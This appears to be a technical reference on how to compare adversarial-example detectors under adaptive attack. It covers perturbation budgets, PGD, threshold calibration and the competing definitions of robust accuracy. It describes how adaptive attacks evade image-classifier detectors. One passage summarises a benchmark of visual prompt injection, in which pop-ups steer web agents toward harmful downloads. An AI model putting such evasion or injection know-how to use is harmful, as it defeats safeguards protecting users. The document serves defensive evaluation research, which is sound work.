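# Comparing adversarial-example detectors under adaptive attack: robust accuracy, perturbation size and false-positive rate

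## What is compared: a classifier, its detector and an attacker who knows both

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. A detector, used alongside the classifier, scores every input for signs of such alteration and rejects those whose score passes a threshold. Researchers compare detectors by attacking them, and they usually measure robust accuracy, which is roughly the share of attacks that fail. Robust accuracy means little unless we also know how far the attacker may alter each image and how many unaltered images the detector rejects by mistake.

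Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that very small changes to an image could change how a neural network classifies it, and attacks and defences have followed each other quickly ever since. *What You See is Not What the Network Infers* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an altered picture of a traffic sign, which a person still recognises as the sign for vehicles over 3.5 tonnes but the classifier labels as a speed limit of 80 km/h.

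### Two conditions on one image

A formal definition comes from Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), in *DLA*. Let f be the classifier, H a human judge, and x an image on which the two agree, so that f(x) = H(x). An altered image x′ is an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, H(x′) = H(x) and f(x′) ≠ H(x′).

An adversarial example is an image with a small change that would not alter the label a person gives it but does alter the classifier's. Researchers who attack thousands of images cannot ask a person about each one, so in practice they assume that a change within the limit ε would leave the person's label the same.

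A detector gives the attacker a second condition to meet. In the notation of Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, g(x) is the detector's score, higher for inputs more likely to be adversarial, and φ is the threshold above which the detector rejects. The attacker now needs a single image x′, within the limit ε, for which

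f(x′) ≠ y and g(x′) ≤ φ,

where y is the correct label. An image that the classifier mislabels but the detector rejects is a failed attack, and so is an image that passes the detector with its correct label intact. A detector therefore need not catch every altered image, only the ones that the classifier gets wrong.

Many experiments use targeted attacks, in which the attacker picks a particular wrong label t beforehand and must reach f(x′) = t. An untargeted attack may end at any wrong label. Bryniarski and colleagues estimate that untargeted attacks are about an order of magnitude easier. They test with targeted attacks, reasoning that a detector that fails against those will certainly fail against untargeted ones. But a detector that scores well against targeted attacks may still fail against untargeted ones.

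Four detectors recur in the comparisons, and g computes something different in each. Trapdoor, which Shan, Wenger and colleagues describe in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), plants artificial weaknesses in the classifier and flags inputs whose internal activations resemble those the weaknesses produce. DLA (dense-layer analysis), by Sperl and colleagues, trains a second network to recognise attacks from the activations of the classifier's dense layers. SID (sensitivity inconsistency detector), which Jinyu Tian and colleagues describe in *Detecting Adversarial Examples from Sensitivity Inconsistency of Spatial-Transform Domain* (2021), compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier whose decision boundary differs. ContraNet, by Yang and colleagues, generates a new image from the input and its predicted label and rejects the input if the two images look different. A more recent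 detector proposal, *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), still cites the first three.

### The perturbation budget

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it depends on how one measures the size of a change. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the common choices: the number of pixels changed (the L0 measure), the ordinary Euclidean length of the change (L2), and the largest change to any single value (L∞). Comparisons between detectors mostly use the last,

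‖x′ − x‖∞ = maxᵢ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|,

so the attacker may change every value in the image at once, provided that none of them moves by more than ε.

Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. Two budgets come up again and again. At ε = 0.01 each value may move by 2.55 of the 255 steps. At ε = 8/255, about 0.031, it may move by 8 steps, which is 3.14 times as far. (An attacker who has to save the result as an ordinary image file can use only whole steps, so the real choice is then between 2 and 8, and the ratio rises to four.)

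Papers often give ε without a unit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write ε = 8 for one dataset, on a scale to 255, and ε = 0.3 for another, on a scale to 1, so the "8" is by far the smaller budget. Other authors print 8/255 as 0.031 or round it to 0.03. On the scale to 1, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which a classifier can label correctly only by luck. Mądry and colleagues make this point about an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, a score that is evidence of a weak attack.

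### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to find adversarial examples within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires the classifier's parameters to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The gradient has one number for each colour value, which measures how the classifier's error would change if that value rose a little. An untargeted attack runs as follows.

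1. Start from the original image plus random noise, no larger than ε in any value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct label y.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than ε from its original, set it back to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

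Steps 2 to 4 amount to one formula,

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f, xₖ, y)) ),

in which Π stands for the clipping in step 4. For a targeted attack one puts the chosen label t in place of y and subtracts the step, so that the loss for t falls.

Mądry and colleagues attacked a classifier that they had adversarially trained, meaning trained on attacked images to make it resist them. They used steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 (both out of 255). The classifier labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after a one-step attack, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. A robustness score measured this way is an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it.

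How much lower it could go is partly an empirical question. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no attack that relies on gradients alone would do much better, but they were considering a classifier without a detector. Plain PGD does not take g into account, so Bryniarski and colleagues devised a variant called Orthogonal PGD for the harder search for an input that meets both conditions.

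### CIFAR-10

Most of these comparisons use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs and trucks. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a split of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with exactly 1,000 test images from each class. Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 3,072 values. If an attacker changes every value by the full allowance ε, the Euclidean (L2) length of the change is 0.55 at ε = 0.01 and 1.74 at ε = 8/255, which helps when a paper reports its distances in L2.

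Attacks run faster on small images. On a single graphics processor, Bryniarski and colleagues needed a few minutes for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs. But CIFAR-10 does not suit every detector. One that they tested looks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels, and its designers chose ImageNet because they thought images of CIFAR-10's size were too small to contain enough of these relations.

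### What the attacker knows

A black-box attacker cannot see the classifier's parameters, but can send it images and read its outputs, or build adversarial examples on a substitute model in the hope that they also fool the classifier. A non-adaptive white-box attacker has full knowledge of the classifier and can run PGD on it, but ignores the detector. An adaptive attacker has full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, and designs the attack to work against them together.

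Papers use these names differently, especially "white-box". Yang and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defence, and "adaptive" for one who knows everything, though in a footnote they also call the adaptive setting white-box with respect to the defence. Carlini and Wagner use "white-box" for an attacker with access to the detector. Shan and colleagues define a "basic white box" attacker, who has access to the classifier but not to its training data or the detector, and distinguish further attackers by what they know about the trapdoors.

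| Name of attacker | Used by | Has the classifier? | Knows the detector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | yes | no, and unaware of it |
| Limited-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | yes, if it is a separate model | its type and training method, but not its parameters |
| Perfect-knowledge | Carlini and Wagner | yes | yes |
| Static | Shan and colleagues | yes | no, and unaware of it |
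| Skilled | Shan and colleagues | yes | that trapdoors exist, but not their shape or place |
| Oracle | Shan and colleagues | yes | every detail of the trapdoors and the activations they cause |
| White-box | Yang and colleagues | yes | no |
| Adaptive | Yang and colleagues | yes | yes |

Robust accuracy can differ greatly between the white-box and adaptive settings. Yang and colleagues tested ContraNet at ε = 8/255, with the detector rejecting 5% of clean images. They report a robust accuracy of 90.6% against PGD in their white-box setting, but only 38.1% against their most damaging version of Orthogonal PGD in the adaptive setting. Treating the first figure as a result against an informed attacker would more than double the apparent robust accuracy.

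### The ten detectors of 2017

By 2017, attempts to build classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and a number of researchers had turned to detection instead. Carlini and Wagner then bypassed all ten of the detectors they took from seven recent papers. Much of the standing of adaptive attacks comes from that study.

Six of the detectors proved much weaker than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which reads the inner layers of the classifier, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple methods. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% while rejecting 28% of clean images.

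To attack each detector adaptively, Carlini and Wagner wrote a loss function that is low only when an image both receives the wrong label and passes the detector, then minimised it by gradient descent. One of the ten detectors was a network retrained with an extra class for adversarial images. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks from someone unaware of it. When Carlini and Wagner targeted the retrained network, they succeeded every time, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

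The loss function mattered a great deal. Another detector switches parts of the network off at random, runs the same image many times, and rejects it if the answers vary too much. The first adaptive attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to a loss whose magnitude varied too widely for gradient descent to work well. They replaced it with an average over several fixed copies of the randomised network, and the success rate went to 98%. Had they stopped at the first attempt, they would have credited the detector with a robustness that it did not have. (It was still the best of the ten: on CIFAR-10 the attack needed about five times the usual distortion, though the changes remained invisible.)

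Carlini and Wagner's 2017 results suggest that keeping the detector secret offers little protection. They also tested an attacker who knows how the defender trained the detector but does not have it, and who trains a substitute on other data. Against the network with the extra class, adversarial examples made on the substitute worked 98% of the time, the same rate as against an undefended network, with 4% more distortion. Shan and colleagues do assume some such secrecy, and add that the owner can reset the trapdoors and the detector if either leaks.

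Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who proposes a detector must show that it catches known attacks and also defeats attackers who know about it. Later designers began testing for this. Sperl and colleagues tested DLA with the 2017 study's loss function and some of its published code, Shan and colleagues tried several adaptive attacks on Trapdoor, and Yang and colleagues devoted much of their paper to adaptive attacks on ContraNet. These evaluations were more honest but still not conclusive, because a designer's own adaptive attack can fail for the same reason as the first attempt on the randomised network.

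Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the DLA detector with Orthogonal PGD. With the detector set to reject 5% of clean images, the attack succeeded on 37.4% of attempts at ε = 0.01 and on all of them at ε = 0.031. With the detector set to reject 50%, the success rates fell to 16.3% and 71.8%. Selective PGD, a related attack, reached 83% at ε = 0.01 and the 5% setting. The share of attacks that the detector stopped therefore ranged from none to about five-sixths, depending on the test conditions. Ranking DLA against another detector first requires knowing why its score changes so much with ε and the false-positive rate.

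## Setting the threshold to a chosen false-positive rate

A detector's false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the defender's threshold φ. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also rejects more clean images. A comparison between two detectors is therefore fair only if both reject the same share of clean images, so researchers choose the FPR first and derive the threshold from it.

### From clean scores to a threshold

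1. Set aside clean images that played no part in training the detector.
2. Run the detector on each of them and sort the scores.
3. For an FPR of N%, put φ where N% of the scores lie above it. With 1,000 images and a target of 5%, φ is the 51st highest score, and 50 images exceed it.
4. Freeze φ and every other part of the detector, check the FPR on fresh clean images, and only then begin the attack.

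The images used to set the threshold must be new to the detector because a trained network often gives familiar images lower scores than new ones, and a threshold based on familiar images would then be too low. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, describe a detector that uses a second network to check the classifier's label. They reserve 15% of the training images for setting thresholds and another 15% for choosing between versions of the detector, and keep the official test set for the final evaluation.

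The calculation of the threshold φ uses no attacked images. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, set their threshold this way, so it did not depend on any particular attack. Keeping φ fixed also matters, because a researcher who changes it after seeing the attacks can choose the value that makes the detector look best.

The false-positive rate also depends on which "clean" images are used to measure it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a detector for models that steer robots from camera images. Its designers added harmless patches of random noise to clean images and chose a threshold that rejected fewer than 5% of them. The same threshold rejected an average of 1.7% of ordinary clean images for one robot model and 0.9% for another. If this detector were compared with one calibrated at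 5% on ordinary images, the two would have different false-positive rates on those images.

### A 2026 detector calibrated at 2%

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) applies the procedure to a vision-language model, which takes images and answers in text. The detector, SAEgis, converts the model's activations into 32,768 features, few of which are active at once, and selects the 256 that respond most strongly to attacked images. An image's score is the average number of these features active per part of the image. The threshold is the 98th percentile of the scores of 100 held-out clean images, for a target FPR of 2%.

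A threshold keeps its false-positive rate only on inputs similar to those used to set it. On test images from the same dataset, SAEgis's threshold worked roughly as intended. The published precision and recall imply that the strongest version, which combines three layers of the model, wrongly flagged between 0 and 5 of 100 clean images, depending on the dataset and the attack. But when the designers calibrated a single-layer version on everyday photographs and tested it on medical images, it flagged 41 of 100 clean images in one experiment, while the three-layer version flagged 13. The medical images activated more of the 256 features even without an attack, so the threshold set on photographs was too low for them.

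### ROC curves and what AUC can hide

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of attacked inputs that the detector rejects. As φ falls, TPR and FPR both rise. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible φ. For a detector that guesses at random, the curve is the diagonal where TPR equals FPR. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

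AUC weights FPRs between 60% and 65% as heavily as those between 0 and 5%, although nobody would run a detector that rejects 60% of clean images. Suppose one clean image in ten scores higher than every attacked image, and the other nine score lower. The detector then has a high AUC, 0.9, but catches no attacks at any FPR below 10%.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far got a similar result when they attacked their own detector. Against one L2-bounded adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, the AUC was 64.5%, above the 50% expected from guessing. But at an FPR of 5%, the detector caught only 2.7% of the attacks, fewer than the 5% it would have caught by rejecting images at random. On a dataset of photographed house numbers, the AUC was higher, at 71.5%, but the TPR was lower, at 2.4%.

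A detector can also have a high AUC even though its TPR falls steeply at low FPRs. Yang and colleagues report AUCs of about 0.98 for ContraNet against attacks that ignore the detector. When they lowered the FPR from 5% to 3%, the TPR against PGD dropped from 92.6% to 83.6%, so the share of missed attacks more than doubled. Bryniarski and colleagues found that, under attack, Trapdoor's ROC curve rose above the diagonal only past an FPR of 70%, which is too high to be useful.

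### Why papers report 5% and 50%

The 5% level is a convention and isn't based on any property of CIFAR-10 or the needs of any application. Xu and colleagues used it in 2017, and Bryniarski and colleagues cite that work as a precedent for their own use of it. One wrongly rejected image in twenty might be too many for a busy service.

Bryniarski and colleagues report the attack success rate at an FPR of N% (SR@N) for N = 5 and N = 50. They describe 50% as an extreme upper bound, since a detector at that rate discards half of all clean inputs and halves the classifier's accuracy. If attacks still succeed at that setting, the detector won't stop them at any practical threshold. Yang and colleagues call 50% the worst case, but that is true only for people who submit clean images. Robust accuracy is normally higher at 50% than at 5%, because the detector rejects more inputs, both clean and adversarial.

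### The random-rejection baseline

How much of a score at 50% is due to the detector's skill? Imagine a detector that ignores the image and rejects each input with probability q. It rejects a share q of clean images, so its FPR is q. Put it beside a classifier that the attacker fools every time. An attack then fails only when the detector happens to reject it, which also happens with probability q. Therefore

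robust accuracy = q = FPR.

A detector that rejects images at random gets 5% robust accuracy at FPR 5% and 50% at FPR 50%. An attacker with a single attempt per image cannot lower these figures, because rejection does not depend on the image. A real detector with a robust accuracy below 50% at FPR 50% is worse than chance. This can happen because an adaptive attack may push the scores of altered images below those of typical clean ones, so the detector rejects clean images more often than attacks.

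To compare results at different FPRs, one can rescale the score so that random rejection gets 0 and a perfect detector gets 1:

rescaled score = (robust accuracy − FPR) / (1 − FPR).

A robust accuracy of 60% at FPR 50% becomes (0.60 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.20. A robust accuracy of 24% at FPR 5% becomes (0.24 − 0.05)/0.95, which is also 0.20, although 60% looks far better than 24%. A robust accuracy of 40% at FPR 50% becomes −0.20. (The rescaling is this reference's own calculation, not a published measure.)

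If the classifier resists a share r of attacks by itself, the baseline for random rejection at rate q rises from q to r + (1 − r)q. The adversarially trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues labelled 45.8% of images correctly after twenty steps of PGD. Random rejection would raise that to 48.5% at a rate of 5% and to 72.9% at 50%.

The same arithmetic is useful outside image classification. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested defences for web agents, AI programs that operate websites on a user's behalf. The attack pages show an ordinary-looking pop-up whose button leads to a harmful download or an attacker-controlled page. One defence, DeAction, compares each action the agent proposes with the user's task. For agents that read a list of the page's elements as well as a screenshot, DeAction lowered the success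 rate of non-adaptive attacks from 89.3% to 70.4%, but it also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Stopping that share of runs at random would have lowered the success rate to about 25%.

### Detectors with several thresholds

When a detector has more than one threshold, the FPR of the final decision is the one that matters. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a separate threshold for each class, set at the 95th percentile of that class's clean scores. Each image is compared only with the threshold for its predicted class, so the overall FPR is a weighted average of the per-class rates and stays near the 5% target. On three datasets it was between 5.1% and 5.6%.

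False alarms accumulate when any one of several tests can reject an image, as with ContraNet's three. If three independent tests each reject 5% of clean images, together they reject 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. Setting each test to 1.67% guarantees a combined rate of at most 5%, but this is stricter than necessary if the tests tend to reject the same images. A better method is to run the whole detector on the clean images and adjust the thresholds until the combined rate matches the target. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) offers a more formal method for the related problem of detecting inputs unlike the training data. It uses clean calibration inputs to convert each test's score into a p-value, roughly the share of clean inputs that score at least as high, and combines the p-values under a limit on the overall false-alarm probability.

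A detector that requires two tests to agree is easier to calibrate. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Its detector raises an alarm only if the average of three scores exceeds the threshold and a separate classifier confirms it. The classifier can only remove alarms, so if the averaged score alone has an FPR below the target, the whole detector does too.

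### Sampling error

A measured FPR is an estimate. If the true rate is p and the test uses n independent clean images, the standard error is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

For p = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so about 95% of such tests would measure a false-positive rate between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set, the standard error is 0.2 points. The threshold adds further error because it is also set from a finite sample.

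Measuring low false-positive rates requires many more images. Wan and Yang calibrated on 50,000 clean images and tested on another 100,000, of which their detector wrongly flagged 27 and the strongest competing detector 89. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. On 1,000 images, each detector would probably have flagged one or none, too few to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues ran each web-agent detector 60 times on harmless pages and got no alarms. Even if those runs were independent, a detector with a true FPR of almost 5% would raise no alarms in 60 runs one time in twenty, and these runs covered only 20 pages, three times each.

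The plain quantile rule leaves the true FPR above the target in about half of all calibrations. Wan and Yang instead use the Neyman–Pearson rule, which limits the probability of exceeding a target α to a chosen δ. Sort the n clean scores from lowest to highest and take the k-th as the threshold, where

k = min{ r : Σᵢ₌ᵣⁿ C(n, i) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ }.

With 1,000 images and both α and δ at 5%, k is 962, so only 38 clean images lie above the threshold instead of 50. The defender gives up a few detections in return for the guarantee. At a target of 2% and the same δ, the rule needs at least 149 images, more than the 100 used to calibrate SAEgis. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) derives an upper bound on the FPR that holds for all thresholds at once, so the defender can look at the whole curve before choosing a threshold. Both methods assume that later clean inputs resemble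 the calibration images.

### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain as many attacked images as clean ones, whereas most real inputs are harmless. Xu and colleagues gave this as their reason for limiting the FPR instead of maximising accuracy. If a share π of all inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are true is

π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR ).

On one balanced test SAEgis caught 99 of 100 attacks and flagged 2 of 100 clean images, so 98% of its alarms were true. If only one input in a thousand were an attack, the same two rates would make fewer than 5% of its alarms true. At the rates that Wan and Yang measured for their own detector, 99.97% of attacks and 27 in 100,000 clean images, the figure would be 79%. (In both cases the attacks ignored the detector.)

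### Recalibrating after retraining

Defenders often respond to a successful attack by retraining the detector on it. Retraining changes the scores of clean inputs as well as attacked ones, so the old threshold φ no longer gives the same FPR. The defender has to score the clean inputs again and reset φ before comparing the retrained detector with the original.

Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages. The attack's success rate fell from 91.5% to 0% for agents that see only screenshots and from 87.0% to 0% for those that also read the page's elements. To measure false positives, they replaced the pop-ups' text with legitimate notices and removed the harmful links. On these pages, the false-positive rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for screenshot-only agents and from 1.1% to 76.7% for the others. On harmless pop-ups from another benchmark, it rose from 0% to more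 than 40% for both kinds of agent.

The drop to 0% therefore reflects both whatever the detector learned about attacks and a much higher rate of rejecting pop-ups of any kind. To separate these effects, one would raise the retrained detector's threshold until it again flagged 1.1% of the harmless pop-ups, then count the attacks that got through. Rescaling cannot separate them, because a detector that stops every attack gets a rescaled score of 1 whether its FPR is 1.1% or 76.7%.

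## Counting successful attacks: what robust accuracy includes

Two researchers who use the same threshold and attack can report different robust accuracies if they count successes differently. Three definitions recur in work on detectors, and their results differ most when the false-positive rate is high.

### Three definitions

Bryniarski and colleagues count targeted attacks. For each image they draw a label t at random from the wrong ones. With the threshold φ set for an FPR of N%,

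SR@N = (attacks with f(x′) = t and g(x′) ≤ φ) / (all attacks).

This rate does not show how much of the result is due to the classifier and how much to the detector. In Bryniarski and colleagues' example, an SR@5 of 94% could mean that the classifier gave 94% of the images the target label and the detector caught none of them, or that the classifier gave every image the target label and the detector caught 6%.

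Yang and colleagues call an adversarial example successful if it fools the classifier and passes the detector, and define

robust accuracy = 1 − (successful adversarial examples) / (all adversarial examples).

They treat robust accuracy as the complement of SR@N, and when they compare ContraNet with older detectors, they subtract Bryniarski and colleagues' success rates from one. Clean images affect either measure only through the threshold, so a detector that rejected every input would have a robust accuracy of 100%.

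Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, closes this loophole. He treats the classifier and detector as one function F, which returns either a label or the symbol ⊥ for a rejection. The robust risk with detection is the probability, over images x with correct label y, that

F(x) ≠ y, or F(x′) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x′ within distance ε of x.

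Robust accuracy with detection is one minus this risk. The defender succeeds on an image if it labels the unaltered image correctly and, for each altered version within the budget, either keeps that label or rejects the version. Rejecting an unaltered image is therefore a failure. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) uses the same rule for classifiers that may abstain.

Most papers do not report Tramèr's measure, but they often give enough to bound it. If FNR is the share of attacks that the detector misses, the risk is at most

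FPR + FNR + the classifier's error on clean images.

Tramèr applies this to a CIFAR-10 detector with an FPR of up to 20%, an FNR of up to 19% and a clean error of 5%. These published figures imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The true value could be higher, because adding the three rates counts an image twice if it fails in two ways. A useful bound can't be calculated from an AUC alone.

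Tramèr's definition never penalises rejecting an altered image, however small the change. That may be too lenient, since some services must label images that contain a little harmless noise. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) adds a parameter α between 0 and 1, and counts a rejection as an error if the change is no larger than αε. With ε = 8/255 and α = 0.25, the system must correctly label any image altered by up to 2/255 and may reject only images altered by more than that. Setting α to 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary robust error of a classifier that cannot reject.

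### The same 1,000 images under each definition

In this invented example, a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 clean test images correctly. At an FPR of 5%, the detector rejects 50 clean images, 40 that the classifier labeled correctly and 10 that it labeled incorrectly. The system returns a correct label for 900 clean images and fails on the other 100.

The attacker picks a random wrong label for each image and runs an adaptive attack. The 1,000 altered images end up as follows:

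- 200 get the chosen label and pass the detector;
- 50 get some other wrong label and pass;
- 150 keep the correct label and pass;
- the detector rejects the remaining 600.

SR@5 is 20%, so its complement is 80%. Yang and colleagues' formula, applied to any wrong label, counts 250 successes and gives 75%. For Tramèr's measure, suppose that 60 of those 250 images were already among the 100 clean failures. The total is then 100 + 250 − 60 = 290 failures, and the robust accuracy with detection is 71%. (A stronger attack could lower it further, since the definition covers every possible alteration and not just the one that the attacker found.)

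At an FPR of 50%, the detector rejects 500 clean images, 455 of them correctly labelled, and only 485 clean images pass with the correct label. The attacker tries again and succeeds far less often.

| | FPR 5% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images labelled correctly and accepted | 900 | 485 |
| Attacks that reach the chosen label and pass | 200 | 20 |
| Attacks that reach another wrong label and pass | 50 | 10 |
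| Images that fail when clean, under attack, or both | 290 | 520 |
| 1 − SR@N | 80% | 98% |
| Robust accuracy, any wrong label | 75% | 97% |
| Robust accuracy with detection (Tramèr) | 71% | 48% |

Raising the FPR improves the first two scores by about 20 points and lowers Tramèr's by 23. Any detector that rejects half of all clean images fails on those images before an attack begins, so its robust accuracy with detection cannot exceed 50%.

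Published results show the same gap. Yang and colleagues paired ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier, attacked the combined system with Orthogonal PGD at ε = 0.01, and reported a robust accuracy of 99.2% at an FPR of 50%. On Tramèr's measure, the same system could score at most 50%.

The word "accuracy" can also mislead because robust accuracy counts rejections as well as correct labels. In the example at an FPR of 5%, the robust accuracy of 75% consists of 600 rejections and only 150 correct labels. *GAT* (2019), which describes a classifier that can reject inputs, therefore reports an error rate, which is the share of attacked images that the system both accepts and mislabels. Because the system can reject images, this error rate does not equal one minus the share of correct labels.

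### Targeted and untargeted attacks

SR@N counts an attack aimed at "truck" as a failure if the classifier labels the image "frog", even if the image passes the detector and would count as a successful untargeted attack. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) scores targeted and untargeted attacks separately.

The larger effect comes from the choice of target. CIFAR-10 has nine wrong labels for every image, and some are much easier to reach than others. Suppose an attack with a random target succeeds 2% of the time, as in the example at an FPR of 50%. An attacker who accepts any wrong label can try all nine targets and needs only one to work. The success rate stays at 2% if every target works on the same few images, but rises to 18% if each target works on different images. A robust accuracy of 98% against random targets could therefore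 be anywhere from 82% to 98% against this attacker, and an attack designed to be untargeted might lower it further.

A single paper can use both targeted and untargeted attacks. Yang and colleagues tested ContraNet with untargeted attacks when the attacker was unaware of it, but with targeted PGD attacks when the attacker adapted to it. *Be Your Own Neighborhood* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2022) also includes a target label in the loss for its adaptive attack on BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with transformed copies of itself.

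The attacker's goal can also change within a single table. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) trained detectors on adaptive attacks, a method they call RADAR. They adopted SR@5 from Bryniarski and colleagues but defined the attacker's goal as any wrong label. Their table compares RADAR's scores with older ones for Trapdoor, DLA and SID, which come from attacks aimed at random target labels. A random target is harder for an attacker to reach than any wrong label, so the mismatch favours the older detectors. If the attack on RADAR was equally well designed, the table understates RADAR's lead.

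### Which attacks belong in the denominator

In the example, attacks succeeded on 250 of the 1,000 images, or 25%. These 250 include 50 images that the classifier mislabelled and the detector accepted before anyone altered them, so an untargeted attacker succeeds on those without changing them.

Some researchers therefore count only the images that the classifier first labels correctly. *SAIPAS* (2025), which describes attacks on systems that recognise vehicles and other targets in radar images, defines a fooling rate this way:

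fooling rate = (images labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (images labelled correctly before it).

With a detector added, the example has 200 successes among 940 images, or 21%.

A third choice is to divide by only the attacks that fooled the classifier. Suppose that 550 of the 600 rejected images were also misclassified. Of the 800 attacks that fooled the classifier, 250 (31%) passed the detector. For the same experiment, the three choices give success rates of 21%, 25% and 31%, and robust accuracies of 79%, 75% and 69%.

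The gap widens when the classifier resists many attacks by itself. Yang and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks on classifiers, against an adversarially trained classifier. Its robust accuracy was 57.14% alone and 84.96% with ContraNet. So 42.86% of the attacks fooled the classifier, and 15.04% of all attacks also passed the detector. ContraNet caught about 65% of the attacks that fooled the classifier, although the system as a whole stopped 85% of all attacks.

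Both figures are useful, but they answer different questions. The 65% describes the detector, and the 85% describes the protection that a user gets. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) argues for the second kind. If a defence confuses the attacker so well that only a few hard cases get past the classifier, the detector may miss most of those few and look poor, while very few attacks succeed overall. The paper links the two by

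overall success = (share of attacks that fool the classifier) × (1 − detection rate).

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) uses the same product, which is correct only if the detection rate is measured on attacks that fooled the classifier. In the example, 800 of the 1,000 altered images (80%) fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 550 of those 800, or 68.75%, which gives the correct 25%. The detector caught 60% of all 1,000 altered images, and using that rate instead would give 32%.

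The two detector papers from November 2026 both leave out failed attacks. Vashagh and Razavi-Far use only images that the classifier labels correctly, assign target labels in advance, and keep 1,000 examples that reach their targets, 100 for each class. Their "bypass rate" is the share of these that the detector accepts. They also report that between 96.4% and almost 100% of the targeted attacks reached their labels, so counting the failed attacks would change the rate little for this detector. A bypass rate of 57%, for instance, corresponds to between 55% and 57% of all attempts.

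Wan and Yang compute detection rates on images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and any wrong label counts. They test every detector on the same altered images, so the ranking within the paper is fair. Their 99.97% detection rate still cannot be compared with a robust accuracy measured under Orthogonal PGD, because their attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

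| Source | Attacker's goal | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|
| Bryniarski and colleagues | a random wrong label | all |
| Yang and colleagues | any wrong label (non-adaptive); a chosen label (adaptive PGD) | all |
| Lapid and colleagues | any wrong label | all |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far | a label assigned in advance | those that fooled the classifier, from images first labelled correctly |
| Wan and Yang | any wrong label | those that fooled the classifier, from images first labelled correctly |

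The false-positive rate also depends on which clean images are counted. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) allows the system to reject at most 1% of the clean images it labels correctly, and places no limit on rejecting the others. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) also counts only rejections of correctly labelled images, but divides by all clean images and allows 10%. In the example, the detector that rejects 50 clean images, 40 of them correctly labelled, has an FPR of 5% by the usual definition, 4.3% by the 2019 rule and 4% by the 2023 rule.

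### Clean accuracy with a detector

Robust accuracy leaves out clean images, so a paper needs a second number for them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks anyone who proposes a defence that can abstain to report its effect on clean accuracy, preferably as a curve over all thresholds. *GAT* uses the strict measure, which is the share of clean images that the classifier labels correctly and the detector accepts.

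Yang and colleagues use a more generous formula:

clean accuracy = (correct and accepted + wrong and rejected) / (all clean images).

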